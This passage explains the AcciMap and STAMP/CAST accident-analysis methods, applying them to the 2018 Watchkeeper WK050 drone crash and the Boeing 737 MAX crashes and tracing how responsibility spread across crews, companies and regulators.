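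Douer and Meyer think that as machines improve, people will eventually have to choose between letting them act alone and limiting their use. Keeping a person in the loop as a compromise could mean that the person is there only to satisfy a regulation. This may be too pessimistic for work in which the person has information that the machine lacks, such as a doctor who can talk to the patient. Their own model gives such a person a substantial share of the responsibility. Still, an organisation should be able to say what the operator contributes before it makes the operator answer for the result.

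When the operator contributes little, the tracing condition requires that someone else understood the system and had a role in it. It provides no procedure for finding that person among several companies, a purchasing department and a regulator.

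## AcciMap: linking decisions from government to the workplace

An AcciMap is a diagram of a single accident that links events at the workplace to earlier decisions by managers, companies, regulators and governments. It helps an investigator search for the people who understood a system and had a role in it, though it does not establish whether any of them deserves blame. The method is based on research by Jens Rasmussen at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

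Rasmussen's group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. From accident records, the researchers saw that they also had to study the operators' displays, then the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually managers and the law. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) concluded that combining the findings of each discipline did not explain the whole system. When engineers made one part safer, people often adapted in ways that cancelled the benefit. Rasmussen proposed a model, now known as the Risk Management Framework, in which decisions at six linked levels control a hazardous process.

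### Commands going down and reports coming up

| Level | What it passes down | What it receives from below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Reviews of operations |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |
| Work | The hazardous process itself | |

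People at each level have to interpret what they receive from above. Legislators weigh safety against employment and trade, regulators turn the law into rules for particular kinds of workplace, and companies add the details of their own equipment. Information going up also passes through each level. If the defence analyst's speed target leaves no time for checking, the head of the agency will find out only if somebody logs the problem and each manager in between passes it on.

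The framework therefore predicts that accidents will have contributory factors at several levels. Many should involve a rule that did not fit the work, or a warning that never reached anyone who could act on it. One of these problems can cause the other. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) gives an example from radiation oncology in which frontline staff act unsafely partly because managers wrote a flawed procedure, and the managers left the flaw in place partly because staff under-reported similar incidents.

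The levels also adapt at different speeds. Rasmussen observed that management was changing much more slowly than technology, and legislation more slowly still. If he was right, accidents should be more likely soon after new equipment arrives, while people still work under rules written for the old equipment.

Rasmussen argued that in practice nobody follows rules to the letter, because the people who write instructions cannot foresee every local condition and staff usually have several tasks at once. Civil servants can even strike by "working to rule". After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did, and to punish that person. Rasmussen was not surprised that, by his account, accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Investigators would learn more from a broken rule if they also checked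 how often people broke it when nothing went wrong.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

The best-known part of the framework describes how work becomes less safe over time. A workplace can fail because it runs out of money, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers who press for efficiency move the work away from bankruptcy, and staff who find easier methods move it away from overload. Both changes tend to bring it closer to the boundary of safe performance. Safety campaigns counteract this, but people have only a rough idea of where the boundary lies.

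Rasmussen applied this to the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The ferry was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment, trucks carried excess loads and there were too many passengers. Managers had also transferred it to the Zeebrugge route, where the docking procedure was different, and put the crew under time pressure. Those responsible were trying to save money in their own part of the business and could not see how their decisions combined with other people's. Together, these decisions made it possible for one person's act to set off the accident.

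If drift explains an accident, we would expect the unsafe practice to have been routine for some time beforehand, and replacing the last person to make a mistake to do little to prevent another accident. Adding safeguards may also help less than expected. Wong and Pawlicki explain that when a backup prevents an accident, people rarely notice that the main safeguard failed, so it can keep deteriorating. A hospital might ask a second physicist to check every treatment plan, but in an overstretched clinic both physicists could be rushed and miss the same error.

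Drift is easy to see in hindsight because any accident can be described as crossing a boundary. To show that drift happened, and not just one careless decision by an official, an investigator needs records from before the accident that show gradual change, such as loads that rose or checks that got shorter over several months. The records should also indicate that pressure to save money or effort drove the change.

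### How to build an AcciMap

An AcciMap uses much the same levels as the framework. Analysts usually reserve the bottom two for what people did and for the equipment and surroundings. They then work through six steps:

1. Gather the evidence, including recordings, interviews, procedures, contracts, training records and reports of earlier incidents. State the outcome that the map has to explain.
2. List everyone who operated, supervised, maintained, designed, bought or regulated the system. Doing this early makes it harder to forget people who were nowhere near the accident.
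3. Write down each contributory factor and place it at the level of whoever controlled it. The wording should be specific enough to check. "Poor training" is too vague, whereas "the course did not cover failed landings" can be compared with a syllabus.
4. Draw an arrow from one factor to another wherever the evidence supports an influence.
5. Check every arrow, preferably with someone who knows the work and did not draw the map. Look for factors that nothing explains, since these may point to missing evidence.
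6. Write recommendations for each level, and address each to someone with the power to carry it out.

The fourth step needs a rule, or analysts could link almost anything. The 2009 guidelines by Branford, Naikar and Hopkins use a counterfactual test, in which analysts ask whether the effect would probably have been avoided if the cause had been different. An arrow from a budget cut to a shortened course means the course would probably have kept its length without the cut. The analyst needs evidence connecting the two, such as a memo or a witness, because the cut coming first is not enough.

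The same guidelines limit how far back the analysis goes. A factor belongs on the map if somebody could conceivably do something about it, or if the rest of the map makes no sense without it. Gravity is left off a map of an air crash, for example, because no recommendation could change it, even though it passes the counterfactual test. Analysts often have to stop sooner because they run out of evidence. They should then mark the gap at that level, because readers could take an empty row to mean that the government or the regulator had no influence.

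An arrow shows only causal responsibility, not whether the official who cut the budget had a duty to protect the course or could have foreseen the result.

### The crash of Watchkeeper WK050

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone flown from a ground control station. On 13 June 2018, a crew on a training exercise crashed one, WK050, at West Wales Airport near Aberporth. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Safety Authority investigated. In *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), the team behind the review of human-machine decisions, went through the investigation report with four experts. They traced how the information the crew received shaped the crew's expectations, and how those expectations guided its actions. Thales supplied the drone, and Thales UK part-funded this paper too and employed three of its authors.

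Five people were in the control station: two pilots, an instructor, a spare pilot and someone keeping a log. The first pilot, who was in charge of monitoring the drone's systems, decided to land early because of crosswind gusts of up to 15 knots. The first pilot went through the pre-landing checks on the flight reference cards, which included locating the manual abort button, and told the second pilot not to expect a deliberate abort. During the approach, the second pilot turned the drone's camera backwards, the standard way to protect the lens.

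The drone touched down beyond its planned landing point and drifted off the runway to the right. The automatic landing system did not detect ground contact in the time allowed, so it aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The pilots' display showed an alert, but the crew did not see it. They were watching the video, where the grass beneath the drone appeared stationary, and air traffic control had just told them the drone had touched down. They concluded that it had landed on the grass.

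The first pilot pressed the manual abort button two or four seconds after the automatic abort (Lynch and colleagues give both figures) and got no response. The pilot knew that the drone lost speed much faster on grass and that the engine had to be cut quickly, and so cut it. The drone, then about 40 feet up, glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point, less than a mile from a school holding a sports day.

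The official report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident", according to a BBC story reproduced in UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*. The report added that if the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its climb and could have tried to land again. The engine cut therefore passes the counterfactual test. Analysts using an AcciMap also examine why a trained pilot would cut the engine of an aircraft in flight.

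The table below lists the main links. "Report" marks links that Lynch and colleagues attribute to the Defence Safety Authority, and "Lynch" marks links based on their own interpretation. Links marked "inferred" go beyond both sources, and an investigator would have to confirm them.

| Level | Contributory factor | What it influenced | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and surroundings | The display gave little visible indication of the automatic abort | The crew did not realise that the drone was climbing | Report |
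| Equipment and surroundings | The video showed grass | The crew looked at the video instead of the display | Report |
| Equipment and surroundings | The camera faced backwards | The second pilot at first reported a drift to the left instead of the right | Lynch |
| Equipment and surroundings | There were strong crosswinds, and the runway sloped | The accident as a whole | Report |
| Events and actions | Drones had drifted off the centreline at this airport before | The crew did not find the drift unusual | Lynch |
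| Events and actions | The crew knew too little about the automatic landing system | They had a poor idea of what to expect at each stage of the landing | Report |
| Operational management | The exercise put five people in a small station where the pilots were used to three | The pilots could not tell who had said "engine cut" | Report |
| Operational management | The exercise left it unclear who was in command | The first pilot did not check with the instructor before cutting the engine | Report |
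| Operational management | The simulator could not combine a landing time-out, a runway departure and a video feed | The crew had never practised this emergency | Report |
| Company | The ministry and its supplier settled what the simulator could reproduce | The gap in the simulator | Inferred |
| Company | The supplier designed the display and the ministry accepted it | The inconspicuous alert | Inferred |
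| Regulators | Military aviation authorities set the standards for testing and certification | The display entered service with this alert | Inferred |
| Government | No factor with evidence behind it | | Gap |

The links differ in strength. The link to the display is fairly strong, because an obvious alert would have contradicted what the crew believed as they decided what to do. Even so, Lynch and colleagues say only that seeing the alert might have stopped the pilot. People absorbed in a video can miss prominent warnings.

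The simulator's role is harder to judge. It offered about 71 emergencies, while the real system had 760 failures and alerts. Many of the 760 may have been minor, though, and nobody could expect crews to practise them all. Even a simulator with several hundred emergencies might have lacked the combination that confused this crew. The more useful finding is that this simulator could not produce that combination, so instructors could not have used it to prepare the pilots.

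The reference cards are not on the map because an arrow from them to the engine cut would still be a guess. The cards listed what the first pilot should check before landing. Lynch and colleagues do not describe them as a fault, but they do say that the crew did not know the correct emergency procedure. Before adding the arrow, an investigator would want to see whether any card covered a drone that left the runway during an automatic abort.

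There is some sign of drift, in that landings off the centreline may have become normal at this airport, giving the crew less reason to be alarmed by another one. But none of this evidence indicates that pressure to save money or effort had made such landings acceptable, and the crosswinds and the slope may be enough to explain them. The crash is therefore much better evidence for influences from several levels than for Rasmussen's account of migration.

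### Tracing the crash above the control station

Evidence about the ministry and its supplier comes mostly from other accidents. Five of the army's 54 Watchkeepers had crashed in mid Wales by the time the WK050 report became public. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the ministry after inquiries into two crashes in 2017. He thought they did not fully understand how the drone worked, used simulation too little and gave its crews too much complexity to handle. Inadequate training had contributed to one of those crashes, according to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*.

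Felton's criticisms closely match the simulator and display problems of 2018, which makes the inferred links more plausible but does not confirm them. To confirm them, an investigator would need to know who decided what the simulator should include, whether anyone asked for more, and what happened to any such request. It would also help to know when the lessons of the 2017 crashes reached the people who planned the 2018 training.

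Outsiders would find this hard to establish. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released the WK050 report in response to a freedom of information request, it withheld technical details of a contractor's system and processes to protect the contractor's commercial interests. It also removed information that might affect relations with allies. The ministry may have had good reasons, but an analyst would need these kinds of detail to fill in the upper half of the map. The ministry also owned the drone, employed the crew's commanders and ran the body that investigated the crash, so the public depends on it for most of the evidence about its own decisions.

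### What an operator-only account would have recommended

An investigator who looked only at the crew would have found that the first pilot cut the engine in flight, the second pilot reported the drift on the wrong side, and neither read the alert. The obvious recommendations would be to retrain both pilots, tell crews to watch the display during landing, and require the instructor's agreement before anyone cuts an engine.

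Some of this is sensible, but the instruction to watch the display depends on people remembering it when the video seems to show an emergency. Waiting for agreement also has a drawback, because a crew whose drone really was sliding across the grass would need to stop the engine fast. The crew made the decision within nine seconds of seeing the drone leave the runway, and a conversation with the instructor could easily have taken most of that time.

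Lynch and colleagues draw wider lessons for designers of crewless ships. They suggest making such an alert larger or adding a sound, and either switching off the video during landing or training pilots when not to rely on it. They also recommend that simulators cover more abnormal situations, and that crews have a clear chain of command and a briefing on how the vehicle has behaved at that location before. A more noticeable alert would help every later crew, including those who had forgotten their training.

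The paper is less useful at the higher levels. Using the inferred links, an analyst might recommend that the ministry require combined failures in its simulator contracts, and that the regulator test whether crews notice an automatic abort before it certifies a display. Both would be reasonable precautions, but if the inferred links were wrong, they would not address anything that contributed to this crash. After the report's release, Thales said it had already dealt with the "vast majority" of the official recommendations, and the ministry said it was considering all of them.

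### What published AcciMaps have in common

In *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, Hulme (2019) reviewed studies published between 1990 and 2018 and also found more contributory factors at the levels of equipment, staff and operating processes than at higher levels. The review covered several other methods as well as AcciMap, so AcciMap's layout is unlikely to be the only reason for this pattern.

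The pattern is especially clear for drones. Jackson's *Flying uncharted skies* combined reports of adverse events involving remotely piloted aircraft in Australia into a single AcciMap. Most factors concerned equipment, how people did the work, or compliance with procedures. Few concerned organisations, regulators or the government, although systems theory and earlier AcciMaps had led the researchers to expect factors at those levels.

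One explanation is that Rasmussen was wrong about how much the upper levels matter, at least for drones. Another is that investigators do not collect evidence about those levels. Flight data and witnesses are available within hours, while a purchasing decision may be ten years old and its records confidential, as some of the WK050 material was. Hulme's review recommends better incident reporting systems, which fits the second explanation. A fair test would compare ordinary incident reports with inquiries that had the power to demand documents from ministries and manufacturers. If those inquiries also found little above the workplace, that would be evidence against the framework.

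The number of factors is a poor guide to influence. A map of the WK050 crash could list a dozen things that the crew saw, said or pressed within a minute, but only one decision about what the simulator should cover, even though that decision would have affected every crew that trained on the simulator.

Another review, *The big picture on accident causation* (Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, 2020), merged 23 published AcciMaps from different industries into one and sorted their contents into 79 types of factor. It found that some types recurred in major accidents regardless of the industry, and that factors once associated only with operators occur throughout the system. Managers and regulators can misjudge a situation or fail to communicate much as a pilot can, so an investigator who looks for these failures only among the crew will miss them elsewhere.

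Salmon and colleagues recommend that future analysts use their list of types and get more education in systems thinking. Without a shared list, one analyst may record "inadequate training" where another records "management failure", so counts across studies partly reflect the analysts' choice of words. Two analysts may also draw different maps of the same accident. In *Complexity theory in accident causation*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues used AcciMap to look for the features of complex systems in 11 catastrophes. They could attribute a role to those features, but they came to question whether AcciMap could identify them.

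## STAMP and CAST: accidents as failures of control

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a failure to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. By doing so, it adds information that an arrow on an AcciMap does not show, including what the people at the arrow's upper end were supposed to control and what they knew about the results. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for using STAMP to investigate a past accident.

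Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed both STAMP and CAST. When she introduced STAMP, Leveson (2004) argued that most investigators treat an accident as a chain of events, an approach that works well when a physical part breaks. The choice of model influences which facts investigators collect and which factors they call causes.

### Constraints, controllers and process models

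A safety constraint is a limit on what a system may do. *Interaction Theory of Hazard-Target System* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an underground railway, where the doors must stay closed while the train is moving. A controller is whoever or whatever enforces a constraint. It sends commands to the process below it and receives feedback about what that process is doing.

A controller also needs some idea of the state of the thing it controls, which Leveson calls its process model. In a person, this is a belief, and in software it is a set of stored values. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) extend Leveson's methods to software that changes its own behaviour. They note that a process model is an imperfect reflection of reality and may be wrong.

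A wrong process model can cause an accident even when nothing breaks. Suppose a train's software allows the doors to open when the speed sensor reads zero, and the sensor is specified to round any speed below two kilometres an hour down to zero. A driver who has stopped slightly short creeps forward to the platform mark, as the manual instructs. The doors open while the train is still moving, and a passenger falls out. The software's process model was wrong because it recorded a moving train as stationary. Replacing the sensor or the software with an identical copy, or the driver with another who follows the manual, would leave the danger in place.

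Analysts look for four kinds of unsafe command. A controller may give a command that is dangerous in the circumstances, fail to give one that is needed, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The door software's command was of the third kind because it opened the doors too early.

The same analysis applies at higher levels. Somebody at the railway company wrote the sensor's specification, and a regulator may have approved it. Their commands are specifications, budgets and rules, and their feedback is test results and incident reports. If the company's engineers believed that a reading of zero always meant a stationary train, the company's process model was wrong too. Software, managers and regulators can therefore all appear as controllers in one diagram, though this does not make the software accountable. In this diagram, called the control structure,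 each level constrains the one below.

The levels resemble Rasmussen's, but an analyst using STAMP has to state what each controller should have enforced and how it would have known it was failing. If test results never reached the regulator, an AcciMap might have nothing at that level, while a control structure would show that a feedback channel was missing.

### How to carry out a CAST analysis

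1. Define the loss and the hazard. The loss is the harm itself, such as deaths. The hazard is the state of the system that leads to the loss when conditions are bad enough. Then write down the constraint that should have prevented the hazard.
2. Draw the control structure as it existed at the time, with the commands and feedback between controllers.
3. Examine the physical events. Record which equipment failed, and which equipment worked as designed but still contributed.
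4. Take each controller in turn. Establish what it was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, what it believed, and why its conduct made sense at the time.
5. Look for flaws across the whole structure that no single controller explains, such as poor communication, commercial pressure, or changes that nobody reassessed.
6. Derive recommendations for each controller, as with an AcciMap.

The fourth step takes the most effort. Its last question guards against hindsight. An investigator who writes that a pilot "should have noticed" a fault knows which of a dozen signals mattered, which the pilot didn't know at the time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, also warns against "root cause seduction", in which an organisation settles on one cause, usually an operator's error or a technical failure, fixes it, and has the same accident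 again. The slides list a focus on blame as another trap. Critics take this as a sign that CAST lets people avoid responsibility.

The method has a weakness at the same step, because investigators can read a program's stored values from its code and flight data but have to infer what a dead pilot believed. A company's "belief" is even less certain, because its engineers, test pilots and managers may each believe something different.

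### The control structure of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The hazard in both cases was an aircraft diving close to the ground with a crew who could not stop it. A suitable constraint would prohibit any automatic function from pushing the nose down further or more often than an ordinary crew can correct.

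The automatic function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. *Analyses of the Boeing 737-MAX Accidents*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, explains that MCAS made the MAX feel and pitch like its predecessor, the 737NG. MCAS did this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots call such adjustments trim.

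The table gives a simplified control structure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the US regulator.

| Controller | What it controlled | Commands | Feedback it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Boeing's design | Safety standards and certification | Safety assessments, test results, and reports from Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
| FAA | Pilot training | Minimum requirements for flying the MAX | An accurate description of what was new in the aircraft |
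| Boeing | MCAS | Software requirements | Simulator tests, flight tests and reports from airlines |
| Boeing | Crews' procedures | Manuals and checklists | Evidence of how ordinary pilots respond |
| Crew | The aircraft | Control column, trim switches and cutout switches | Instruments, alerts and the movement of the trim wheel |
| MCAS | The stabiliser | Nose-down trim | The angle between the wing and the oncoming air |

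A full analysis would also include the airlines, their mechanics and the regulators in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Indonesian investigators found, for instance, that mechanics had fitted a repaired sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, and that it read about 21 degrees too high.

### What happened on the two flights

On both flights, one sensor indicated that the nose was far too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the crew received alerts about airspeed and altitude. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the plane was not stalling.

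The Lion Air captain used the trim switches on his control column more than 20 times to bring the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived. The Ethiopian crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the emergency procedure required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

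A sensor failed on each flight and gave false readings, but the software did what Boeing had designed it to do. Rose's conference talk, *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), reports a CAST analysis of both crashes. It lists combinations of a failure with intended behaviour among the dangers that conventional assessments struggle to capture. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails, but they cannot assign a meaningful probability to a requirement being wrong.

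### The crew

The crew's duty was to control the flight path and to follow the right procedure when something went wrong. On the Lion Air flight, their process model could not include MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The control column was shaking, the airspeed readings disagreed and the nose kept dropping, and the crew had to work out the cause while flying by hand.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser. Rose compares that expectation with the checklist, which described a runaway as trim movement that "occurs continuously", but MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped and started again. Under the checklist, the crew's task was also complete if the movement stopped after they disengaged the autopilot. When MCAS paused, a crew could reasonably conclude that this was not a runaway, or that it was over.

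Pilots' experience misled them as well. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS. Nothing on the display showed that MCAS was active. An alert that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display.

How much the crews contributed was publicly disputed. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) quotes US Congressman Sam Graves as saying that pilots trained in the United States could have handled both emergencies. There is some evidence that recovery was possible. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and reached Jakarta safely. But a third pilot was travelling in that cockpit and could watch while the other two flew. Feedback from the pilots and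 the airline was also missing. The crew's written report left out the shaking column and the use of the cutout switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how serious the fault had been.

The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots which symptoms to expect and directed them to the runaway procedure. The crew followed part of it but left the engines near take-off power, which is one reason the trim wheel became so hard to turn. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance. A CAST analyst would include the thrust setting and then try to explain it. A shaking column and false alerts seconds after take-off are a plausible explanation, but the evidence cannot show what the pilots were paying attention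 to.

### MCAS

MCAS's only function was to bring the nose down when it rose too high in manual flight with the flaps up. Its process model depended on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. The software never compared the two readings, so it had no way of detecting that its information was wrong.

The software also made poor use of the pilots' corrections. According to Rose, a single activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and the pilots could counter it with their trim switches. Doing so reset the system, which waited five seconds and then activated again if the sensor still indicated that the nose was too high. A human co-pilot would soon suspect a disagreement if the captain kept reversing the same input, but the software treated each reversal as the start of a new cycle.

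The effect depended on how long the pilot held the switch. Suppose that MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot brings it back 1.5 degrees. The aircraft then goes one degree further out of trim with every cycle, reaching four degrees after four cycles. A pilot who removes the full 2.5 degrees each time keeps the aircraft level for as long as he or she can continue doing so. A safety assessment that considers one activation and one correct response would miss this difference.

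### Boeing

Boeing was responsible for finding the hazards in its design and for telling regulators and pilots what they needed to know. Its process model included a written assumption that pilots would recognise continuous unintended nose-down trim as a runaway and follow the procedure. Rose found that this relied on a second, unwritten assumption that a faulty MCAS would always produce continuous trim. Engineers usually list an assumption because they have some doubt about it, so they tend to leave out the ones nobody doubts.

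Engineers classify a fault by how severe its consequences would be, which depends partly on how they expect the crew to respond. Because Boeing's written assumption was that the crew would respond promptly, it gave an MCAS fault a lower severity, which allowed a simpler design. The Indonesian investigators concluded that relying on one sensor had met all the certification requirements on this basis.

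Some of this made sense at the time, because the industry's standard guidance was for engineers to assume that crews follow documented procedures. Boeing also had a commercial reason not to look too closely. It was selling the MAX as an update that required little extra pilot training, and a US House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators demanded simulator sessions.

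Boeing's tests did not supply the feedback that might have corrected its assumptions. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes simulator tests in which pilots faced unwanted trim movement without the false sensor reading that would cause it in flight, and therefore without the shaking column and other alerts. Their reactions revealed little about how a crew would respond to the movement and the alerts together. However, the House committee reported that in 2012 a test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's assessment allowed about four seconds, and the company did not pass the result to the FAA.

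Commentators disagree about whether Boeing reasoned badly or concealed what it knew. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a detailed engineering blog post, argues that Boeing hid nothing in its safety assessment of MCAS and reached its conclusions through "faulty, but openly-declared, stove-pipe reasoning". Prosecutors accused Boeing of misleading the FAA. Both could be right, since the post is about the engineering file, while the criminal case was about what Boeing told a different group of FAA staff, the officials who set the training requirements.

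Rose attributes much of the problem to the industry's assessment methods, which offered no systematic way to uncover hidden assumptions. This explanation is useful to anyone rewriting the standards, but it could understate Boeing's part, since the guidance did not prevent the company from connecting the second sensor or repeating the simulator tests with the alerts switched on. In the thesis behind the talk, Rose also reports that STPA, Leveson's companion method for finding hazards before an accident, would help to overcome the assessment methods' limitations. However, Leveson supervised the thesis, and the scenario is easier to find when the analyst already knows how two aircraft crashed. A stronger test would give engineers the original design without telling them its history.

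### The Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA had to decide whether the MAX was safe and how much training its pilots needed. It did not check every part of the design itself. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer, whose employees then act on the agency's behalf, and Congress had encouraged this. The FAA could not easily have hired enough specialists to avoid delegating, and European regulators use similar arrangements.

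Delegation changed the feedback the FAA received, because the people who reported to it on Boeing's design worked for Boeing. In a control structure, they were both part of the controlled process and the sensor monitoring it. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, quoted by MIT Sloan, found "management and oversight weaknesses" and a structure that did not ensure these employees were adequately independent.

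The FAA's process model was out of date. Boeing had first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During testing, the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that investigators found Boeing had not told key FAA personnel about changes to the software before the agency certified the aircraft and set the training requirements. Other FAA staff knew something about the changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, concluded that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its significance hard to recognise.

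The first crash gave the FAA much better feedback, and the agency had 133 days to act on it before the second, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. Even that estimate, which the House committee later published, assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only on 13 March 2019, after many other countries had done so.

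### Flaws across the whole structure

The checklist, the safety assessment, the training requirements and the FAA's estimate all depended on the crew responding quickly and correctly. The mistaken belief that pilots would do so weakened all four, though they looked like separate safeguards on paper. An analyst who examined each organisation separately might well have reported four unrelated errors.

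There is also fairly good evidence of the gradual change Rasmussen described. MCAS became about four times as powerful during development, and each step had a sensible engineering reason. Pressure to avoid training costs discouraged anyone at Boeing from reopening the question of what pilots should know.

Recommendations follow for every controller. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls on the column. The FAA now requires simulator training. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019) reports that in September 2019 the NTSB called for changes to how manufacturers assess new designs, including their assumptions about pilots who face several alerts at once. Experts from the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities in Europe and Brazil have since studied whether to use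 STPA in certification.

### Who was held to account

US prosecutors charged one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. He had dealt with the FAA officials who set the training requirements. In November 2016, after a simulator session, he messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators about MCAS. Prosecutors presented this as the start of a fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

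A CAST diagram that shows Boeing as one controller would not have helped that jury much. Boeing as a company knew that MCAS worked at low speed, because its engineers had extended it to do so, but the trial depended on what Forkner himself knew and intended. To address this problem of many hands and support a judgement about individuals, an analyst would have to divide Boeing into engineers, test pilots, managers and directors, each with a separate process model.

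The case against the company lasted longer. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but agreed to suspend the prosecution in return for payments and better compliance. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. In 2024, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025, the department negotiated a new agreement that did not require a guilty plea.

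Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as a fine of $243.6 million, $455 million for safety and compliance programmes, and $444.5 million for the victims' families, or about $1.3 million for each person killed. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he had no authority to refuse, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026, and Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that it declined in May to reconsider.

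Prosecutors defended the agreement by arguing that a jury might have acquitted Boeing entirely, and the Forkner verdict suggests that this risk was real. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families supported the deal. Paul Cassell represents families who opposed it. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), he objects that the appeals court called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. He also points out that the families had already won a finding that Boeing's deception directly harmed the passengers, because an honest account of MCAS would have led to training that prevented the crashes.

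The table compares the outcomes with the control structure.

| Controller | What followed |
|---|---|
| Crews | The pilots died, and some politicians and commentators blamed them |
| MCAS | Boeing redesigned it |
| Boeing, as a company | It paid fines and compensation, with no criminal conviction and no criminal trial |
| Boeing's chief technical pilot | A jury acquitted him |
| Boeing's chief executive | He lost his job in 2019, and later paid a $1 million civil penalty over statements to investors |
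| FAA | Congress and the Inspector General investigated it, and Congress changed the law. No official faced charges |

Families have also sued Boeing for damages. In 2026 a Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports a later award to the family of a United Nations engineer. Boeing had accepted responsibility for the crashes, so the Stumo jury decided only how much the company should pay. Her mother, Nadia Milleron, said in Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter's Death in Boeing Crash* that the trial "was not about accountability". She has a point by Bovens's definition, because the jury imposed a consequence but nobody from Boeing had to explain to it why MCAS used one sensor.

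The FAA had to explain itself to Congress, which then changed the agency's powers and duties. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and penalises them for interfering with employees who act for the regulator. These provisions directly address the broken feedback channel. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence. The same month, it announced that it would again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019.

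The two lists differ most in Boeing's middle ranks. People there approved the use of a single sensor, extended MCAS to low speeds without repeating the tests under realistic conditions, and decided that the manual need not mention MCAS. The House committee questioned some of the people involved, but no court has tried any of them for those decisions. Prosecutors brought only one person before a jury, the employee who passed Boeing's description of MCAS to the regulator.

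## One fatal crash analysed by several methods

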